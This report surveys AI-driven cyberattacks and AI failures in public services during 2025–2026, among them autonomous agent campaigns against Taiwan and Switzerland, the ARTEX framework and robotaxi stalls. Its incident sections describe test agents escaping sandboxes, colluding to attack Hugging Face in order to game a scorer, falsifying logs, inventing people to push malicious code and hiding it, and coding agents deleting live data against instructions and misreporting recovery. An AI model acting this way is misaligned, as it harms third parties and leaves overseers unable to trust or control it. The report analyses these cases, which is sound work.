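In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream published research about an attack on Taiwan's government. Dream had found the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes 12 waves of attacks over roughly four days in early July, with up to eight agents working in parallel on different targets or methods. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Between waves the system looked up published weaknesses that might apply to its target, and it could change its approach without human help.

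People still did a good deal of the work. They assembled the system from two open-source agent projects, and someone chose the target and the objective, as the security specialist Cris Thomas points out in Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies*. Dream also stresses how much careful adjustment such a system needs. Whether this was the first autonomous attack on a government, as several headlines said, depends on how much human involvement "autonomous" allows, since the targets in Anthropic's 2025 case also included government agencies.

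The reports disagree on whether the attackers breached the energy companies, which is the most important question for critical services. SecurityBrief Asia writes that the operation moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) also reports that the attackers breached them. But CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream's post, which says that the attackers expanded the operation to these organisations, "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Scanning is the first stage of an intrusion, so Dream's post, the best evidence available, supports only an attempted breach of the energy companies. None of the reports describes a loss of power or of control over a plant.

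Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August without blaming any state, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. This makes the attack itself hard to doubt, but the details are less certain. The ministry dates the start of the attack to 20 July, about two weeks after the waves Dream describes, though the ministry and Dream may have been looking at different phases. The archive is also the attackers' own record, and an agent's reports of success can be wrong, as the 2025 campaign showed.

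### The attacks on American water systems

In July 2026, during the US war with Iran, hackers attacked the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports signs of Iranian involvement. According to *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), the hackers affected water pressure in some of the towns hit by that summer's attacks, and officials there told residents to boil water as a precaution. So these attackers reached physical equipment, which the agents in Taiwan apparently never did.

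It is much harder to say whether the attackers used AI. On 17 August CBINEWS reported that there was no evidence that they had. Most of the victims were small systems whose controllers were open to anyone on the internet and had default or weak passwords. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, said the attackers had used controller flaws that people had known about for years and never fixed.

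Within days, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies issued a warning that seemed to contradict this. They described "an active threat" from AI-generated malware aimed at a widely used family of industrial controllers in the energy, water and farming industries. Sabin adds that the targeted device had played a key role in the water attacks.

Both reports can be true, because the agencies were describing how attackers had made their tools, which the advisory calls "AI-assisted development". If someone asks a chatbot to write a script and then runs it by hand, the attack is not AI-run, because the person still chooses the steps. The August warning also does not prove that anyone used the script in Minnesota in July. The two events involve similar equipment, but the advisory does not identify the attackers.

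A small water company probably can't tell whether a person or an AI agent attacked it. Its records might show that someone logged in to a controller with the default password, but the entry would look the same in either case. Investigators have a better chance of finding out if they recover the attackers' code, find their files, as Dream did, or get logs from the company whose model the attackers used.

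If AI did help, it probably helped most after the attackers got in, because knowing what to do with a pump controller takes expertise that guessing a default password does not. Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain the device or study its manuals, and that AI now saves them much of that work.

The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the country's wider power supply. Mueller has medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. In late August, key details were still unknown, including the type of plant and which devices the hackers had reached. Sabin's report contains no evidence that they used AI in the British attack.

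### ARTEX

The attackers who targeted Taiwan had to build their own system, but later attackers could download one called ARTEX. It is an open-source program for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents works out the steps and carries them out. A developer released ARTEX in July 2026, and criminals and state-backed groups were using it by August.

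The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) lists victims in finance, government, energy, health care, telecommunications and other sectors around the world. Some intrusions took under three hours from first targeting to privileged access. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with little expertise attack many targets at once and needs hardly any human involvement after they set the goal.

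The alert gives two examples of damage:

- Attackers seeking money stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.
- Attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service from ConnectWise, a US software company. According to the alert, this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further organisations' accounts.

The second number may be an overstatement. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprinted the alert six days later, refers instead to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts, which may have caused no damage. The FBI may have corrected its text.

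ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses. Attackers mostly choose cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the FBI says are reasonably capable and lack visible safeguards. Anthropic shut out attackers who were using its models in 2025, but no American company can do the same to attackers who use DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's models are also much less capable than the best closed models, so the victims' defences must often have been poor.

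The agents also generate heavy traffic that can set off alarms, and in at least one case security software blocked their attempts to move on to the computers that manage an organisation's accounts. But the FBI is concerned that an attack can finish before the defenders have organised a response.

*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer has denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. The developer took it down on 8 October, but other people already had copies. Researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and 24 November, and 90% of them first appeared after the takedown, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The count shows how fast the tool spread, but it is a poor measure of attacks because some panels belong to researchers and security testers.

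On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to all similar tools. ThreatRoundup reports that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. The FBI notice names no victims and gives no number of incidents. The same week, the US agency CISA said it had responded to incidents at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations.

### Italy and Switzerland, November 2026

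Italy's national cyber response team issued a bulletin on 23 November about campaigns in which several agents compromised large numbers of systems within a few hours. In one case a coordinating agent gave tasks to five others, which together covered every stage from scouting to keeping access. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own*, reports that the agents broke into some organisations only to reach others through their systems. The bulletin names four tools, including ARTEX, and lists 81 flaws linked to the campaigns. Faisal doesn't say how many victims there were or what they lost, so the bulletin is better evidence of how the attacks worked than of how much harm they did.

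The next day the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced its first confirmed cases. The Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* reported that the agents had broken into the victims' systems in every case the centre knew of. Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) gave a "100%" success rate in its headline, but that figure did not hold for long.

| Date | Cases | Break-ins | Victims |
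|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Not given | All | Companies and infrastructure operators in at least two sectors |
| 26 November | 5 | 4 | 3 infrastructure operators (2 breached), 2 others (both breached) |
| 2 December | 10 | 3 | 6 cantonal authorities (1 breached), 2 financial firms (neither), an IT provider and an educational institution (both) |
| 7 December | 12 | At least 4, one of them a paid test | The same ten, one in the postal sector and one not described |

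The agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the figures for 26 November to the Swiss broadcaster SRF. Constantin (2026) notes in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that SRF did not explain why one attack had now failed when, according to the notice two days earlier, all had succeeded. The simplest explanation is that someone reported a failed attack during those two days.

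The number of break-ins then fell from four to three while the number of cases doubled, probably because the two counts cover different groups. Schütz's five cases included small and medium-sized companies that came forward voluntarily, whereas Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) describes the December reports as attacks on critical infrastructure. For infrastructure operators alone, attacks rose from three to ten and break-ins from two to three, so the two counts are consistent.

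Swiss defences cannot have improved enough in a week to explain the drop in the success rate. Failed attacks began to appear in the count after the agency published an alert and gave infrastructure operators technical signs to check for. An organisation that has lost data will investigate and may find signs of an AI agent, but one that has blocked an attack has little reason to ask what kind it was until an alert tells it what to look for. Even 30% is probably too high a success rate, since many failed attempts must still go unnoticed or unreported.

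In these reports, "critical infrastructure" includes cantonal authorities and, apparently, a university, as well as power, water and telecommunications companies. None of the eleven victims that the agency had described by 7 December was a power or water company. Researchers carried out the postal "attack" in a bug-bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find its flaws.

Schütz said there had been no major outages. The best-documented loss was at the university in Lugano, where attackers took data on about 8,000 users in mid-November. Alan Valnegri, the university's operating director, is most worried about identity theft, since the thieves could apply to banks or public authorities in other people's names. Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reports that the university's logs pointed to an automated attack because the intruder opened all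 the files at once. This is fairly weak evidence of an AI agent, because an ordinary script can do the same.

### Patching within 24 hours

The Swiss agency now advises organisations to install critical security updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release. Italy's response team says a monthly update cycle is no longer acceptable for such systems, and that owners should disconnect or isolate any system they cannot update straight away.

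The agents in the Swiss cases got in through easily guessed passwords and known flaws. Once a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can learn that the flaw exists, and an agent can find the organisations that still have it far faster than a person could. Waiting two weeks to install an update may therefore no longer be safe. Updates don't fix default passwords, so the agency also recommends adding a second login check and putting fewer systems on the internet.

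Utilities will find this advice easier to follow for office computers than for plant equipment. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace told Sabin that infrastructure operators have equipment that is difficult to update and that they cannot simply switch off. It is usually better to take a pump controller off the internet, which would have stopped many of the attacks on American water systems. Updating quickly is also risky, because an organisation that installs every update within a day has little time to catch a faulty one like that of July 2024.

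### Warnings about worse to come

The agencies broadly agree about the trend. Switzerland expects more and faster attacks, Canada issued a similar warning on 21 November, and Britain has seen a rise since September. People disagree about whether these attacks are early signs of a disaster.

Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI predicts in CBINEWS that attackers will use AI to disable the safety systems of critical infrastructure, causing physical disasters. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, argues that an AI able to carry out an entire attack on infrastructure without help could do harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons and might be easier to obtain.

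Robert Lee of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, argued in the Financial Times in November 2026 that talk of worst cases distracts from the ways states and criminals already use AI. Schütz does not expect an "apocalypse" of attacks either, and points out that an agent cannot get into a system with no flaws.

The cases so far fit Schütz's point well. Almost all of them involved weak passwords and old flaws, and the attacker in the firewall campaign did badly against well-maintained networks. But this is only partly reassuring, because few organisations have no flaws, and the laboratory tests showed that the newest models can find previously unknown ones. Most of the attackers described above were using weaker models.

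Lee is right about where the harm is now, but that doesn't show Kellermann is wrong. No agent is reported to have reached a plant's safety systems, so we don't know how one would fare against them. The nearest thing to evidence is a combination of two kinds of case. People have disrupted water systems through controllers that were open to the internet, and agents have broken into hundreds or thousands of badly protected systems in a short time. An attacker who aimed such agents at exposed controllers could probably hit far more than 30 small utilities at once. But a severe national incident would require hitting a great many small utilities, and large ones are less likely to leave their controllers exposed.

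In practice, the two camps would often recommend the same precautions. A water company that takes its controllers off the internet protects itself against both today's criminals and the attack Kellermann fears.

### What case reports miss

Many attacks never become public. The small Swiss companies came forward voluntarily, and others no doubt kept quiet. The Swiss agency treats reports as confidential and publishes details only if doing so helps protect others or the victim agrees. Without a count of all attacks, nobody can work out what share of them involved AI, or whether agents succeed more often than people.

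Some victims report an attack but cannot tell that AI was involved. The cases with the best evidence came to light because the attackers used an AI company's own service or left their files where researchers could find them. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on private computers and deleted the evidence afterwards would be much harder to identify. The public record therefore probably overrepresents careless attackers relative to skilled ones, who are more likely to attempt something severe.

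Other errors inflate the count of attacks that used AI agents. Security testers use the same tools as criminals, so a test can be counted as an attack, as happened in the Swiss postal sector. After a month of alerts about AI agents, a victim may also attribute any fast attack to one. The firms that publish much of this research sell protection against such attacks, which gives them an incentive to overstate the threat.

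Even a perfect report of a single attack would not show whether the attacker needed AI. Someone who got in with a default password might have succeeded without AI, but more slowly. AI's contribution is clearer when one person attacks hundreds of organisations in five weeks, which would normally take a larger group.

A break-in that had done no harm when it was reported could still cause an outage later. The intruder in the firewall campaign seemed to be preparing for ransomware, and state-backed groups often scout infrastructure long before they use their access.

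The absence of a severe incident so far is weak evidence that one is unlikely. If such incidents happened at random at a constant rate of 2.4 a year worldwide, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in the 15 months since the attacks Anthropic reported began. The record therefore rules out only a very high rate, and most attackers in that period used models much weaker than the best ones available now.

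## Attacks that AI agents began without instructions

Attackers in Taiwan, Italy and Switzerland used AI agents as tools, but agents can also start attacks themselves. In at least seven incidents between January and July 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real people or systems that nobody had told them to attack. All seven happened during tests, and none interrupted a critical service. Most are better documented than criminal attacks because the testers have the agents' instructions, logs of their actions and the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

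### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many got online, contacted each other and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

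Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the best account of the attack's scale. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand transcripts but could redact non-public information from their report. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread joined in.

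The agents' main motive appears to have been to learn how the test was scored. Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been stuck on tasks that were impossible by mistake. They soon had a way to produce the flags, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They went to Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, but agrees that concern about the scorer led many agents to continue. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

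Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. Another stopped because Hugging Face was outside its task, then resumed after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent that is cautious when tested alone may therefore behave differently in a group.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials.

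Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the hostile activity lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved roughly 17,600 actions. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was or which model it ran on. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a day after a security alert about its systems. By then, agents had gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

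OpenAI has since quarantined the model mainly responsible, isolated its test systems more strictly and paused some training. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The logs may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but someone investigating a utility outage could also encounter falsified logs.

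### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A second incident happened at AISI, the UK body that ran the range tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a test in which seven models had to find protected data in a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

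In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because only human vigilance prevented it.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down every run within an hour. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and redesigning the tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

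Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but this rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed.

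In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulated copies to test whether the model could be defended because it took the people for part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

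Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's follow-up. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training improved or because they more often recognise a test. The answer matters to a utility because better training should carry over to real work, whereas good behaviour that depends on recognising a test might not.

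### The cases in Anthropic's own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs, and the company found a fourth in August. In each case, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation's computers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

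| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, in four runs | Took credentials and user data, deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public repository | 15 real systems ran it; the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
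| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access |

The Opus 4.7 case is partly one of mistaken identity, since the model had instructions to attack a company of that name. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse because early in the run it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded again that everything was simulated.

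Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In July it had considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It had also been somewhat reassured that its internal research model, the newest of the three it had examined, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. By September Anthropic had changed its mind on both points. When researchers reran the internal model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. When they edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 also kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

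Newer models are better in this respect but still not safe. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs. It has since added live monitors that can block actions, set security requirements for outside testers and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as these four. The 481 million figure shouldn't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the model had no opportunity to reach the internet in most of those runs.

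### The Australian Medicare portal

The agents in all the cases above were told to hack something, but in an Australian case, an OpenAI agent had an ordinary research task. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test on 18 June. It broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, run by the government agency Services Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

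Australians learned of this three months later from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who criticised OpenAI's response. The government then began checking its other systems for breaches by agents, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. The known harm is small, but the case weakens the argument that models attack outside systems only when someone gives them the role of a hacker.

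### What an attack on a utility would take

To start an attack that cut off a city's water, an agent would need access to the company's systems, a goal that the attack served, enough time before anyone stopped it, and a target whose failure would hurt people. The incidents of 2026 met the first three conditions to varying degrees, but none met the fourth.

The agents reached outside systems both when testers had allowed internet access and when they had tried to prevent it. Most of the break-ins in Anthropic's records needed only basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Many of the American water systems attacked in July were just as exposed, so an agent that scanned 9,000 addresses could plausibly come across one. An agent that a utility had installed to help its staff would already be inside the utility's systems.

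The agents attacked computers to get information, such as a flag, the rules of a scorer or spending figures. Damaging the computers would not have helped, since stealing data from a server requires it to keep running. Such attacks could still cause damage as a side effect. On 4 July heavy activity by OpenAI's agents knocked out one of the company's internal software services, and Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records. Tampering could also directly help an agent reach its goal. For example, a utility might tell an agent to make a pump station pass its safety check by Friday when the station is failing because of a broken sensor. An agent that behaved like those in ExploitGym might break into the safety system and change the limit instead of reporting the fault.

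Hugging Face took about four days to cut off the agents, and AISI took three. The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic found in July dated from April, and a fourth had gone unnoticed since January. By comparison, the agent in Booz Allen's laboratory reached the industrial controls in 16 minutes. Staff at a water company would notice a loss of pressure much sooner than a theft of data, but the damage would already have begun.

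Nobody's safety depended on the systems that the agents entered. Even the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics, isn't needed to treat patients. However, an agent can hit a critical service without choosing it. Mythos 5 did not choose any of the 15 systems that ran its package. The public repository removed the package after about an hour, but an attack on software that many utilities use could spread further in that time.

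An attack that an AI agent starts on its own is probably most likely to become a severe national incident if it spreads through shared software, because the agent could then reach many organisations without learning how each plant works. Such an attack would more easily cause A$2 billion in losses than 200 deaths. An attack on a single small water system that an agent came across by chance would be unlikely to do either, and large plants are better protected.

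### Whether test behaviour carries over to real work

The main reason to doubt that these incidents predict anything about utilities is that the testers had removed protections that customers normally get. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. AISI wrote in August that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, though this was before the Medicare case became public.

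These are good reasons to expect a much lower rate in real work. But organisations now give agents long tasks, real credentials and internet access with little supervision, and even a low rate can produce incidents across many tasks. If, hypothetically, an unprotected agent attacked an outside system in one of every 100 tasks it could not complete, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 attacks per million such tasks. Impossible tasks are also common outside laboratories, because people forget passwords, lose files and set deadlines that nobody can meet.

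Not every operator will have these protections. Filters on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and it advises other defenders to have such a model ready. This advice is sensible for a utility too, but following it would put a capable agent close to sensitive systems with no outside provider monitoring it. OpenAI expects open-weight models to soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

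Monitoring helps only if the monitor does not simply accept the agent's account of its actions. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that no real system was involved. A utility can protect its most dangerous equipment more simply by giving the agent no connection to it. An agent that can read maintenance records but has no route to the pump controllers cannot change their settings, whatever it concludes about its task.

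## Cases of AI failing in services the public depends on

AI can also interrupt a service without attacking anything, sometimes by following a cautious rule when caution causes harm. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, driverless taxis blocked streets, and coding agents deleted data or contributed to website faults. None came close to a severe national incident, although one stopped taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

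Public agencies have examined the San Francisco taxi case in some detail. Evidence on the other cases comes mainly from journalists and the companies involved, whose accounts often disagree.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes it also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

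A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. If 25 requests arrived each minute and staff could answer only 20, 150 cars would be waiting after half an hour, and the last of them would wait another seven and a half minutes. Stopped robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

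Waymo (2026) supplied some figures at the request of California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, over 96% of which ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights. Requests began to overwhelm staff at about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

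The city's transport agency, SFMTA, replied for itself and for the police, fire and emergency departments. Its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Besides the ambulance, Waymo cars delayed firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire. SFMTA does not report what happened to the ambulance's patient.

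Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They were already handling about 40% more 911 calls than usual when they made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, presumably because the suspension stopped new rides but didn't clear the cars already stuck in the road.

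SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were for each remote worker. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how likely a repeat is.

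It seems fair to count the robotaxis' stops as a failure of an AI system, but not the whole traffic jam. The power cut started the trouble, and the city says it is difficult to separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, saw an "operational management failure" in the handling of so many confirmation requests at once, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, but the confirmation requests are part of the driving system, and a human driver at a dark junction does not need anyone's permission to go.

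Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can mark a blacked-out area so that cars there send fewer requests. These fixes are specific to the December failure, and other shared faults can still stop a fleet. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and again blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Texas has taken a broader approach, introducing rules that require operators to have licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked emergency crews (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*).

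### Wuhan, March 2026

The second large stoppage seems to have started inside the company's own systems. Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. A traffic police officer said 100 or more had stopped, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway, but no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

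Some passengers got through to the company much more easily than others. One pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an employee, who blamed a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). In *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, another passenger said the system repeatedly cut off the emergency call and that getting through took more than 20 calls to the company's ordinary number.

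Baidu suspended its robotaxi service across the city the next day and did not restart it until around the start of August, and then only in outer districts. China's regulators also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026) and later resumed issuing them in some cities (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*). Passengers could presumably take ordinary taxis instead, which would have made the four-month loss of service less serious.

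The cause is still uncertain. The police suspected a "system failure", and in early September Baidu had published neither the cause nor its fixes. 凤凰网科技 attributes the stoppage to Baidu's cloud system. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily thought that a safety self-check had stopped the cars. Both could be right, because a lost connection could trigger such a check. In that case the driving software may have made no mistake. The cars almost certainly shared a fault, since a hundred of them stopped on the same evening, but nobody has shown that the fault was in the AI.

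Stopping when something seems wrong is a sensible rule for one self-driving car on a quiet street, but if a whole fleet does it at once, the stopped cars become a hazard. In other critical services, it may be unsafe for an AI system to stop even once. If triage software halts, for example, someone still has to decide which patients go first.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other organisations, so an agent that disrupted its core systems could affect many services at once. The Financial Times reported that AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing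 system*.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one tool, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and it correctly argues that any tool or person with the same access could have done the same damage. Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the outage. The agent's choice was probably part of the cause too, because a careful engineer would rarely delete a live system in order to change it. AWS employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon calls that report "entirely false", and the public evidence does not show which account is correct.

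A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping website in one week. The longest kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices and account details for six hours. An internal document that Amazon prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. CNBC also saw internal documents citing AI-assisted changes, according to Fortune (2026).

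Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had based on an outdated internal wiki. The deleted phrase shows that someone at Amazon suspected a pattern, which is weaker evidence than an investigation that found one. Amazon also has an interest in the answer because it sells AI coding tools, and employees under pressure to use such tools may be quick to blame them.

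Even Amazon's version is relevant to critical services, because many utilities have old manuals and diagrams that no longer match the plant. Experienced staff know which ones to ignore, but an AI tool that reads them all may not.

### Two deleted databases

AI's role is much clearer in a case from July 2025, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using the agent to build an application and discovered the deletion on the ninth day. The agent also fabricated data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent deleted the database despite an instruction to make no more changes without explicit permission.

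The AI then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025). The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, because someone who believed it might have given up on the data or spent weeks rebuilding it.

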